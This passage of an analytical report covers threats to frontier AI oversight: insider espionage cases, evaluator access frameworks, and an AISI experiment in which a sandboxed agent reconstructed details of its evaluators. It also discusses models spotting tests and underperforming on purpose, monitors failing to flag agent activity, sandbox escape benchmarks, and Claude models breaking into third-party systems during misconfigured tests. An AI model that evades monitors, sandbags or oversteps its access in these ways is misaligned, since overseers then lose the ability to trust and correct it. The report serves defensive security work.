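An attack with a score of 1 can still succeed, and the score applies to only one operation. If ten attackers each make one independent attempt with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. RAND acknowledges that repeated attempts raise the total risk, but the scores do not include this effect.

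It also gives reasons to think the estimates are too low. The experts don't know every attack method, and many analysts judge feasibility by what an attack would cost from scratch, although a state that already has the tools can reuse them for much less. The scores also cover only foreign governments working in secret, so a developer whose own government spies on domestic companies faces a harder problem.

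The 2026 estimates draw on a smaller group of twenty specialists. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten completed worksheets. The researchers interviewed eight experts in more depth. Three participants had expertise in human intelligence, and only one each in supply-chain attacks and AI safety. Participants rated each vector on a two-point scale, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score may therefore reflect how many experts considered an attack feasible rather than how often it would work.

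The researchers then compared attackers' scores with the estimated strength of defences, looking for security levels that were too weak or too strict. They refer readers to an appendix for the full results, but the appendix contains no scores, so outsiders can check only the general findings.

Both sets of estimates are also old for this field. The experts gave their 2026 ratings more than a year before publication, and AI agents have become much better at hacking since. RAND warned in 2024 that the feasibility of some vectors could change substantially.

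### When the target is knowledge

A frontier model's weights take up terabytes. A developer can keep them on a few servers, ban copies on laptops and watch for unusually large transfers. But an algorithmic insight may be a few lines of code or a sentence said at dinner. It also exists in several forms at once, such as a program, a slide and a researcher's memory. Securing one of these doesn't protect the others.

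The vectors for surveillance and human contact multiplied because overhearing a meeting might deliver a whole insight, whereas it would be at most a small step towards stealing weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count six vectors as new: surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, looking over someone's shoulder, former employees, drawing secrets out in conversation, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks information.

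The experts treated human intelligence as the most serious threat, partly because AI researchers are used to discussing their work and may not realise which details are secret. They also rated attacks through shared software as highly feasible for every level of attacker, but considered tampering with hardware suppliers much harder for attackers at levels OC1 and OC2. Internal AI tools create another route, because a coding assistant with access to everything can reveal restricted work to an employee who isn't permitted to see it.

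Stolen knowledge is less immediately useful than stolen weights, because a thief needs computing power, data and engineers to use a training method. But a thief who has these can apply the method to one model after another.

Oversight processes depend on both files and insights. The original record of a test is a file, which a developer can lock away. Test questions and knowledge of what a monitor tends to miss are more like insights, because several people need to know them and one conversation can reveal them. If these leak, the developer can write new questions or change the monitor, which is easier than inventing a new training method. A good map of weak points would record how quickly each secret could be replaced.

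### What an agent learned about its evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how much of such a map an AI agent could draw from inside an evaluation, and published the experiment in April 2026 as *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*. AISI ran OpenClaw in a sandbox, blocked its access to outside networks except to reach the language models it needed, and told it to find out as much as it could about how and why it was there.

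The agent identified AISI and the full name of the employee running the test. It also worked out which cloud provider and hardware AISI was using, and how its internal systems passed requests to AI models. It found the names of more than a thousand models that AISI had fine-tuned, and used them to reconstruct an accurate timeline of the institute's research.

NeuralTrust, an AI security company, points out that the agent did this without exploiting a software flaw or escaping from the sandbox, since the information was available from inside.

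AISI tried to harden the sandbox after each round. One change put an intermediary between the agent and the institute's internal systems, with dummy credentials, to conceal who was running the test. The agent found other ways to recover the same information. Removing access is likely to work better than disguise where the test permits it, since an agent being evaluated rarely needs a list of everything else its evaluator has worked on. But some tests require agents to use outside websites and tools, and AISI notes that an agent could include what it has learned in its requests to them.

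The other danger is that an agent which recognises a test may behave differently, perhaps by deliberately underperforming. Removing every clue that it is being tested might not help, because an unusually empty environment is also a clue.

The experiment shows what an agent could find when told to look, but not how often one would look without being told. Still, the agent reconstructed a good part of AISI's systems from scraps of information that nobody had thought of as sensitive, with far less knowledge of the institute than an employee would have. AISI published an update on the security of its evaluations on 1 October 2026, covering recent changes and remaining work.

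### Using AI to find the gaps first

AISI used the same kind of ability for defence in a second study, *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (July 2026). The study describes a two-week search for weaknesses in a separate copy of AISI's research platform that contained no real data. The team assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's work or steal credentials.

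Three methods of mapping weak points were tried. In the first, a coding agent read the platform's source code and reported possible flaws. In the second, an agent explored the running system by itself. In the third, a security researcher directed the model and approved each action.

Having an AI model read the source code took the least effort to set up and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many were exaggerated or impossible to exploit. Some described deliberate design choices, and in others the model had missed a protection elsewhere in the code. Only experienced engineers could sort the real problems from the rest, so this method ended up using the most staff time. Ranking the weak points remained slow even though AI had made them easy to list.

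Both of the other methods found a serious fault that nobody had known about. It would have let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data without the victims doing anything. The route involved five separate steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. As Lambert described, a reviewer who checks items one at a time can approve each of them and miss the path that connects them.

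One model found the route for less than £150 in usage fees, and every model AISI tried found something worth fixing. The whole project cost less than £1,000, excluding staff time. AISI fixed the fault, which also affected the platform its researchers actually use, along with weaknesses in access controls and supply-chain security.

The exercise also tested monitoring systems that matched those on the real platform. A basic commercial system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event, while a more advanced one caught some of it. Without such an exercise, a developer might list monitoring as a safeguard on its map and never learn that the monitor doesn't respond to this kind of activity.

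### Whether to publish the map

One objection to publishing maps of weak points is that they save attackers the work of making their own. The usual reply is that defenders cannot fix weak points that nobody has listed. Which argument is stronger depends on how specific the map is.

The objection that publication helps attackers is weak when only general categories are published. RAND says most security experts will already know most of its 38 vectors, and the vast majority have featured in real attacks. But even some senior specialists do not know about certain tools that states use, or assume they could not work. Some defenders can therefore learn a good deal from publication, while capable attackers learn little. Policymakers also benefit, since they cannot judge a company's security promises without knowing what the security has to withstand.

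In TechCentral.ie's *Successful network defence requires a change in thinking*, Lambert also argues that when defenders share what they know about an attack, more researchers study it, security tools improve, and the attackers may lose their infrastructure and have to rebuild it. This argument is persuasive for hacking tools, which defenders can often block quickly, but less so for a weakness in how a company makes decisions, which may take months to correct.

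The objection is much stronger against a current map of one developer that lists the people who prepare its release reviews and the systems that all its checks share. Keeping such a map secret may offer less protection than it used to, because a model cheaply found a five-step route through AISI's platform. But that model started with a researcher's access, which an outsider would first have to obtain.

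AISI's practice falls between the two positions. After fixing the faults, it described the results of its July search but left out the details of the route. For SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of their sandboxes, it published only scenarios based on known kinds of flaw and kept a private set for its own evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *Breaking out*.

Keeping the detailed map private also prevents outsiders from checking whether it is complete, or whether the developer has made one at all. RAND warns that one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond its own company. The developer could show the map to an outside reviewer in confidence, but that would create another copy to protect. The employees who draw up the map will also know better than anyone where the oversight process is weakest.

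## Insiders and the recruitment of staff

A person who corrupts an oversight process needs to make something false look ordinary to the people who rely on it. This requires knowing what checks exist, who reads the results and which records those readers trust, all of which employees learn by doing their jobs. Unlike a thief, such a person may not need to take anything out of the company.

An outsider with enough money and skill can often steal a valuable file without inside access, because copying the file doesn't require understanding how the company uses it. Inside access is harder to replace when the aim is to deceive reviewers. An outsider who altered a score without knowing that another team kept its own copy would probably reveal the intrusion. The employee who prepares the release summary knows about both copies and may be responsible for comparing them.

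Insiders can also do damage by omission. An employee might dismiss a worrying result as a glitch or decide not to report an alert to a manager. Honest staff make such calls every week, so even if someone notices a bad one, it is hard to prove that it was deliberate.

The two best-documented insider cases at AI companies involve taking information. Prosecutors have not alleged in either case that anyone altered a safety finding, but the cases are useful evidence of what ordinary employees can access and how long it takes anyone to notice.

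### The listening device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recording device behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of the set. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI...*, leaders used the room for their own meetings and for briefings with government officials. The model sells for $24. OpenAI recovered no files from the device's memory card.

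OpenAI then put a camera in the room. Prosecutors say that on 5 October it recorded Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer on the product team, checking behind the television. The room had no camera in late September, so no footage shows anyone installing the device. Elsewhere in the building that day, 5 October, security staff found a bag containing Alfozan's documents, his wallet and a second, similar recorder, according to RMF24's *Podsłuch w sercu OpenAI. Urządzenie ukryto za telewizorem*, a Polish report that cites the BBC. OpenAI said it had used its own AI to identify the employee responsible. It fired Alfozan and referred the matter to the FBI, and federal agents arrested him on 9 October.

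Alfozan is a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who became a permanent US resident in 2020 and joined OpenAI in July 2025. Prosecutors allege that he used his wife's chatbot account to research how to build and hide a recorder, then installed the device on about 28 September in a room he had no authority to enter. They also say he asked an internal productivity tool which rooms the company's leaders used.

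Prosecutors also said in a court memo, described in CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office...*, that Alfozan's phone held photographs of at least one other concealed recorder. They said a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly urged him over WhatsApp to join an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, and that he had agreed but wanted to wait until his stock vested. He had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October.

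The allegations grew in November. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian summary of Financial Times reporting, says prosecutors found more than 160 hours of recordings on his personal laptop. They allege that he recorded dozens of meetings during three weeks in September, including at least one between OpenAI and a foreign government. OpenAI found the device about two days after he allegedly installed it, so if prosecutors are right about the three weeks, most of the recordings came from other devices or earlier placements that nobody noticed at the time.

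The charge is much narrower than these allegations. Alfozan faces one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, theft of trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent.

In mid-November they said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had done any of these things, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. A week later, a prosecutor told the court that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. This does not prove theft, because engineers handle confidential material for their work. An October filing quoted in The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* suggested that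 the motive could be personal enrichment, help for a foreign government, or both.

Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November. His lawyers describe him as an over-curious tinkerer who meant no harm, and say the government has produced no evidence that he acted for Saudi intelligence. They also dispute what his travel plans mean. Prosecutors emphasise that Alfozan's wife and baby left the country the day after his arrest on tickets bought by a Saudi military official. The defence says the official is her brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*, a Chinese report citing the Wall Street Journal.

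OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that the employee had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. That statement is reassuring about files but does not cover what people said in the room, and OpenAI made it before prosecutors described the recordings on the laptop. According to prosecutors, meetings there often dealt with unpublished technical progress, capabilities and dealings with governments. Someone listening to them might learn what worried a developer about an unreleased model before anyone had written it down. Prosecutors have not alleged that Alfozan was looking for this. The internal searches they describe mostly concerned OpenAI's meetings with Saudi officials and with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company.

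Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused Alfozan bail in October but on 24 November ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a hearing was set for 3 December. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, although the defence plans to seek a delay. Constantin (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, reports that the trial judge was worried the defence was not receiving all the evidence it should.

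### The Google conviction

The US Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft...* announced four counts of trade-secret theft against Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, in March 2024 and alleged that he had been secretly working for two technology companies based in China. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about Google's AI technology for China's benefit.

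Ding, an employee of a leading AI company, was convicted of stealing its secrets for a foreign country. Alfozan's case has so far established only that somebody hid a recorder at OpenAI.

A falsified safety result would be harder to prosecute than trade-secret theft, because prosecutors would have no stolen documents to show a jury or put a value on, and the employee had permission to edit the record. The law on harm done through legitimate access is unsettled, as Banerjee and Aarne observed about corrupted models. Prosecution can deter insiders, but it is too slow to correct a release decision. Nearly two years passed between Ding's arrest and his conviction, while a developer may decide whether to release a model within weeks.

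### How outsiders approach staff

An insider may start out loyal and turn after an offer or a threat. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint describes what OpenAI tells employees to expect. In one training scenario, a stranger with a child keeps turning up at a playground where an employee takes their own child, and gradually starts asking about the employee's work. Other warnings concern offers of money, eavesdropping in cafes and attempts at seduction. Anthropic and Google have given staff similar warnings.

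These are scenarios, and the report does not say how many such approaches have occurred, but there is a precedent at Twitter. In 2022, a jury found Ahmad Abouammo, a former employee, guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had passed on private information about users linked to critics of the kingdom for hundreds of thousands of dollars. He was sentenced to 42 months in prison. A second former employee accused of helping Saudi officials left the United States before prosecutors could charge him, which helps explain why they have fought so hard over Alfozan's bail.

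An attempt to recruit an insider may look like an ordinary job offer. AI researchers change employers often, and foreign governments and companies recruit them openly, so an ambitious engineer could have a long and friendly correspondence with a foreign official without breaking any law or company rule. The engineer may not realize when the conversation has moved from their career to their employer's secrets.

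Staff moves between companies also affect oversight, even when nobody is spying. A researcher who leaves a safety team still knows about its tests and monitors, even under a confidentiality agreement, so when a key person leaves is a good time to change them.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic before resigning in September, believes Chinese spies are already inside both companies. Pressed on a podcast on how certain he was, he answered "90% sure", according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. The article gives no evidence for the figure. The figure is best read as the opinion of someone who has seen both companies' security from the inside but has not claimed to know of a particular spy.

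The estimate is less extreme than it sounds. If a company has 5,000 employees and each has an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of working for a foreign service, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^5,000, or about 92%. Someone could therefore agree with Coxon and still think that almost everyone at the company is loyal. For the same reason, the estimate is of little use to a security team, which needs to know what an employee working for a foreign service could access.

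Confirmed cases would test the claim most directly. Counterintelligence agencies could publish the number of spies they have found at frontier developers, even without names. A developer could compare its old access logs with the secrets it believes competitors have obtained, or put slightly different versions of a document in different teams' files and see whether one turns up elsewhere. A thorough search that found nothing should lower Coxon's estimate, although a careful spy might escape it. The absence of arrests is weak evidence, because there may be no spies or nobody may have looked properly.

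### What an ordinary employee can reach

The harm an insider can do depends heavily on how much the company lets all its staff see. In a Reuters report carried by NDTV, five people familiar with OpenAI say some staff had worried about this since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. The company kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access to it could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. It also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

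The shared repository was large and confusing, which may once have protected it, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. The same is true of internal documents. Prosecutors say Alfozan repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI tool, about meetings with Saudi officials. If so, he did not need to know which colleague or folder had the answer. Codex also kept a record of his queries, which are now part of the case against him.

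Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes in which researchers stress-test new models. They said employees often modified these tools for their own work, and the company did not always check whether the changes had made them less secure. An insider who wanted to weaken a sandbox could have hidden the change among many legitimate ones.

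OpenAI disputes parts of this account and says other parts are out of date. It says much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the model weights or all of the company's code. It has restricted access to sensitive work and now reviews its internal tools regularly. According to one of Reuters' sources, a senior executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August, which suggests that OpenAI also thought it had much to fix.

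Most of the critical accounts are anonymous, and some describe earlier years, but an outside test gives them some support. The security company Hacktron AI said that in July three of its researchers, using an Anthropic model, broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. Wide internal access therefore also helps outsiders who take over an employee's account.

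### Executives

Companies usually design insider-threat programmes to detect people who exceed their permissions or behave unusually for their role. Neither signal works well for executives, who have wide permissions and a plausible reason to ask about almost anything. The security staff who would investigate them also ultimately report to them. Executives control budgets and promotions, so a subordinate may change a report without an explicit order.

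Overriding advice is often part of an executive's job. Under Anthropic's policy, for example, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, so they would not break the rules merely by approving a model that some internal experts oppose. An executive attacks the oversight process by deceiving others who rely on it, such as a board, an auditor or a regulator. In practice, an attack can be hard to distinguish from legitimate management. An executive who asks a team to recheck a bad result may be showing healthy scepticism, or may intend to keep asking until the result improves.

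OpenAI and Anthropic are under considerable commercial pressure, as each is expected to seek a valuation above $1 trillion when it goes public. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Some of the employees who took security concerns to OpenAI's leaders and board thought afterwards that management cared more about keeping pace with rivals than about security. These are complaints about priorities, not allegations that an executive falsified a safety finding. But they show the limits of reporting concerns to the people whose decisions are in question.

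Restraining executives requires checks they do not control. A company can require every override to go to the board automatically, with the original evidence attached, and can give outside auditors the right to speak to staff without managers present. Anthropic's practice of sharing unredacted risk reports widely among its staff also makes it harder for an executive to send the board an altered version.

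### Countermeasures and what they cost

Need-to-know access lets people see only what their current task requires. Compartmentalisation applies the same idea to whole projects. Both limit what one recruited employee can give away, if the restrictions also cover internal AI assistants.

The most obvious drawback of restricting access between teams is slower research. Researchers who cannot see a neighbouring team's work may repeat it or miss the idea that would have solved their problem. AI research grew out of universities, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to preserve some of the openness of academic research because it attracts staff and helps them make discoveries.

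Secrecy meant to prevent leaks can also make forgery harder to detect, because colleagues can spot a false test result only if they can see the true one. Developers can reduce this conflict by separating permission to read from permission to write. Few people should be able to read test questions or the known weaknesses of monitors, because tests and monitors depend on keeping this information secret. Many people inside the company can be allowed to read the original test results, provided that very few can add to them and nobody can change or delete them. Wider access does increase the risk that an embarrassing finding will leak, but for a developer whose main concern is making the right decision, that is usually the better risk to take.

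Two-person approval requires a second employee to agree before a sensitive action goes ahead. If one employee in 1,000 is compromised and the system picks the second approver at random, the requester and approver will both be compromised in about one case in a million. Inattention is a much bigger problem than conspiracy. If busy colleagues approve four out of five requests without reading them, a lone insider will get past them 80% of the time. Requiring approval for everything slows research and encourages people to approve requests without reading them, so the rule works best for a few important actions, such as changing a test result or switching off a monitor.

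Records that nobody can alter, such as the write-once transcripts OpenAI has recommended, do not protect against an employee who never runs the test. The person who compares the records with the summary should also have had no part in writing the summary.

Whistleblower channels can bring to light some problems that technical controls miss, including pressure from a manager and a colleague's suspicious omissions. They work only if employees believe that the recipient is independent and that reporting will not end their careers. Reports take time to investigate, and some will be mistaken or malicious, so developers should check the evidence before suspending anyone who is accused.

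Vetting raises the hardest question of fairness. Coxon wants mandatory background checks and possibly hiring restrictions like those in the aerospace industry. Several Trump administration officials have called the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies a security vulnerability. They can point out that states often recruit their own citizens and that Ding and Alfozan are both foreign nationals. A government may also have more power over someone whose relatives live within its reach.

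Nationality is a poor guide to which employees are working for a foreign government. If a developer employed 1,000 foreign nationals and one was an agent, excluding them all would remove 999 innocent people, and the foreign service could recruit someone of another nationality. China supplies much of the world's top AI talent, so the loss to research would also be large, and some of the excluded researchers would probably join foreign competitors.

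Checks at hiring can miss recruitment that happens later. Aviv Nahum argues that employers who rely on traditional vetting verify a person's identity and then trust whatever they do. He runs a company that sells insider-risk software, so he has an interest in this claim, but the Alfozan case gives it some support. When OpenAI hired Alfozan, he had lived in California for about ten years and had worked at Meta for five. He had no criminal record, so a criminal background check would have found nothing.

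Rules about conduct and outside interests are fairer because they apply to everyone, and they may also be more effective. A developer can require all staff to declare outside jobs, investments and approaches from foreign officials, and can review unusual access regardless of nationality. Alfozan's public profile listed him as a partner at a Saudi venture capital firm. This is not evidence of wrongdoing, but it is the kind of connection that staff should routinely declare so that the developer can discuss it with them.

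Employees also need to be able to report an approach or a threat without becoming suspects. If a foreign-born researcher expects to lose their job for reporting that an official has contacted their family, they have a strong reason to keep quiet, and their silence gives the official more power over them.

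## Outside evaluators and contractors as a way in

Third-party evaluators and contractors need some of the access that employees have, but they work for organisations that choose their own staff and secure their own computers. A developer that lets an evaluator test an unreleased model therefore depends on that evaluator's passwords, laptops and hiring decisions as well as its own.

Giving outside evaluators deeper access makes their checks more reliable, but it also gives attackers another possible route in. A developer can limit this risk by giving outsiders as little access as possible, but evaluators who can see very little have to trust what the developer tells them about the rest, which makes them easy to mislead.

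### How much evaluators can see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of access to a model. With black-box access, evaluators can send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning, but cannot see its internals. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access is full access, which lets evaluators inspect the weights and internal activity and retrain the model to see how its behaviour changes.

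Evaluators also need information about how the developer built and tested the model, and enough time to use it. Charnock and colleagues combine depth of access and information into three access levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, and might suit a minor update. AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for models much more capable than their predecessors. AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for cases such as when a release decision depends on the result. The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access without defining it, and these levels are an attempt to define it.

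Every level of access given to evaluators carries some security risk. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design. Evaluators who study the safety filters learn where those filters fail. Those who work for several developers may unintentionally pass knowledge from one to another.

The depth of an evaluator's access only partly indicates how dangerous that access is. Evaluators with only black-box access sometimes test a version of the model that never refuses requests, to find the upper limit of its abilities. A malicious evaluator could ask that version for help with a cyberattack without seeing its weights.

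### RUSI's framework

The fullest published treatment of these risks is RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). It draws on three online workshops held between October and December 2025 and on consultations with individual specialists. In all, 39 experts took part, including evaluators, security researchers and staff of frontier developers. Some of them reviewed drafts before publication in May.

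Google funded the project and, as a developer, has an interest in what evaluators can demand. But the paper argues against blanket restrictions on access, and a company looking for an excuse to refuse access would hardly want that conclusion.

The framework has seven risk categories. Model theft means acquiring a working copy of the model, either by taking the weights or by distillation. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about the training methods to build something similar. Model manipulation means altering the model, for instance with a backdoor, so that it behaves differently for everyone who uses it afterwards. A jailbreak or safety bypass gets around the safeguards but leaves the model unchanged.

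The remaining categories are familiar from other industries. Accidental exposure is an unintended leak. Credential compromise means an attacker obtains an evaluator's login, and access persistence means access stays active after the work ends. The paper treats weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real harm, as a possible result of the other risks, although it has its own column in the matrix.

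Few of the paper's real-world examples come from evaluations. In the closest case, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the model's complete weights ended up on a public file-sharing network.

The Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each of these risks. It has eight types of access because it separates training data from evaluation data, while the paper's main list has seven and its summary counts six. A "high" rating means that the access is a primary means of carrying out the attack, which would be significantly harder without it. "Medium" means that the access helps in a meaningful way, and "low" means that its contribution is indirect or limited.

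| Type of access | Risks rated high | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Jailbreak | Evaluators can learn which refusals fail |
| Reading model internals | Model theft; accidental exposure | Someone could copy the weights directly, or leave them in badly secured storage |
| Changing model internals | Model manipulation; jailbreak; weaponisation; access persistence | Someone could plant backdoors or remove safety controls, and keep making changes |
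| Configuration, such as standing instructions to the model | None | |
| Training data | Capability reconstruction; accidental exposure | The data and methods amount to a blueprint |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure | A leak reveals sensitive findings and test methods |
| Connected tools and software | Access persistence | A backdoor in a tool could give an attacker lasting access |
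| Computing infrastructure | Credential compromise; access persistence | Logins are valuable, and this access is the hardest to detect and revoke |

Permission to change a model's internals has four high ratings, more than any other type of access. Hurel and colleagues consider it the riskiest type because it lets someone alter the model's behaviour directly. They describe question-and-answer access and evaluation data as the least risky overall, even though configuration access has no high ratings.

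These ratings are expert judgements, presented as indicative rather than conclusive. They do not measure how often an attack would succeed or how much damage it would do. The matrix also omits the model's capability, so a given login gets the same rating whether it gives access to a mediocre chatbot or a model that can hack into banks.

The study excludes openly released models and access by regulators or law enforcement. It focuses on human actions and mostly sets aside misbehaviour by the models under test, though the two can be hard to separate in practice. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), all four cases in which Claude models broke into real third-party systems occurred in tests built by the same outside partner and mistakenly connected to the internet.

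None of the seven categories covers a corrupted finding, which is a more important gap for the oversight process. The matrix includes evaluation results, but mainly as secrets that might leak or help an attacker, not as evidence that someone might falsify.

The recommended safeguards are mostly standard security measures, such as hardware security keys, logins that expire automatically, protected environments from which evaluators cannot export data, and a check of the evaluator's own security before access begins. Under the recommendations, developers are responsible for all the technical measures, and developers and evaluators share responsibility for nearly everything else. The list has no separate entry for model manipulation, the main danger of the access considered riskiest, although one recommendation is that evaluators retrain models only inside a sandbox.

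### The Mythos Preview case

In April 2026, unauthorised users gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April and limited it to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a few people in a private online forum had been using it since the day of the announcement.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group got in with the credentials of a forum member who works for a contractor that does evaluation work for Anthropic. Fortune (2026) adds that the group guessed where to find the model using information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Bloomberg's source said the group had used the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story appeared.

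Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*.

Screenshots and a live demonstration supported Bloomberg's account, so there is good evidence that the group could use the model. How it got in is less certain, because Anthropic's statement did not confirm the details Bloomberg reported. It is also unclear how far the contractor's employee cooperated. The Next Web describes the employee as apparently involved "at least in part". None of these reports suggests that the group saw or altered any test results.

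Anthropic's assurance about its own systems was only partly comforting. The company had restricted Mythos Preview to keep unapproved people from using the model's abilities, but the group could use them without entering Anthropic's systems. If the group did keep its access for two weeks, nobody who could have cut it off noticed and acted in that time.

The Mercor detail, if correct, also shows how a leak at one supplier can help an attacker who has a login from another. Neither company's security team would have seen the whole route. A developer that vets its own staff carefully may also know little about the people its contractors hire.

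Under RUSI's matrix, this case would count as credential compromise through question-and-answer access, a combination that RUSI rates only medium. That rating is fair for the method, but the case was serious because of the model involved, which a developer using the matrix would have to consider separately.

This is one of two cases in which intruders have used an evaluation contractor or vendor to seek access to a restricted Claude model. In the other, the criminal actor GTG-50020 took credentials from a different vendor's evaluation sandbox but failed to reach an unreleased model. Intruders evidently want logins to restricted models even when they have no interest in safety testing.

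### Why too little access is also dangerous

A developer might respond to such a case by giving outsiders less access, though many evaluators already get little. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In so little time, evaluators cannot easily design tests for a particular model or find out whether a strange result reflects the model's real ability or a fault in the test.

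With shallow testing, evaluators may miss a dangerous ability because they did not find the right way to bring it out. They may also overstate a danger because they could not repeat the test.

Black-box access is particularly weak against a model that behaves differently when it detects a test, because its answers may look just like a safe model's. According to RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, experts at a RUSI event in May thought that evaluators may need access to a model's raw reasoning and some view of its internal activity to deal with this.

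Brundage and colleagues argue that even an accurate test can mislead. In what they call an "abstraction error", the evaluator is right about the part they examined but wrong about the company as a whole. Two of the authors work at Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting models that covertly pursue their own goals, though the authors signed as individuals and not on behalf of their employers.

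An evaluator might correctly find that a developer's main public model is well controlled, but the developer may be using a more dangerous model internally. Or the developer might relax a safety filter after the test, so the report describes a system that no longer exists. Two components that are safe separately may also be unsafe together.

A dishonest manager can more easily choose what an outside evaluator sees than falsify a result. Each statement in the final report would then be true, and a security team looking for altered records would find none. Black-box access to one chosen model offers almost no protection against this, but an evaluator with the right to ask about every model in the company has a reasonable chance of noticing.

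### Levels of assurance

The access levels AL1 to AL3 help developers and evaluators agree on what an evaluator will receive. They do not reduce security risk by themselves, and moving up a level usually adds to it. But specifying access precisely helps security, because a developer that knows a test needs only grey-box access has no reason to hand over the weights.

Brundage and colleagues instead base their four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, on how confident an outsider can be in the audit's conclusion. The levels have confusingly similar names but cover the whole audit, including its length and the auditor's access to staff and records.

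| Level | What the auditor gets | What the audit could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks or months; black-box access to several versions of one system | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Any intentional concealment; undisclosed systems |
| AAL-2 | Months; grey-box access, internal documents and staff interviews | Cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice | Long-running concealment; problems in areas not sampled |
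| AAL-3 | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Compromised monitoring; collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification by several independent teams, with unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced ones. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year.

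AAL-2 is the first level with a real chance of exposing a falsified test result, because auditors repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations. If a release decision rests on 50 evaluations and the auditor repeats 10 at random, a single false result has a 20% chance of being repeated. The auditor can improve the odds by choosing results that fell just short of a danger threshold, where a small change would have had the largest effect.

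Higher assurance levels make internal deception harder but increase what an attacker could gain by compromising the auditor. At AAL-3, auditors would have white-box access to every model and continuous access to internal messages about safety and security, which is more than most employees can see. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do this work in secure environments or on the company's premises, and suggest dividing the most sensitive material among several auditors so that no one person holds it all.

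Another proposal is to use AI to summarise documents that are too sensitive to share. This would protect secrets, but it creates a new weak point for the integrity of the audit, because the auditor has to trust that the summary leaves out nothing important. Running tests inside protected hardware similarly replaces some trust in people with trust in chips and software. This can be a good trade for well-defined tests, but it is less useful for open-ended questions, such as whether managers put pressure on a safety team.

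### Assessors on the developer's premises

Under a third proposal, evaluators work inside the developer's offices with access similar to an employee's. Nuclear power stations and banks already host inspectors this way. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early trials.

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

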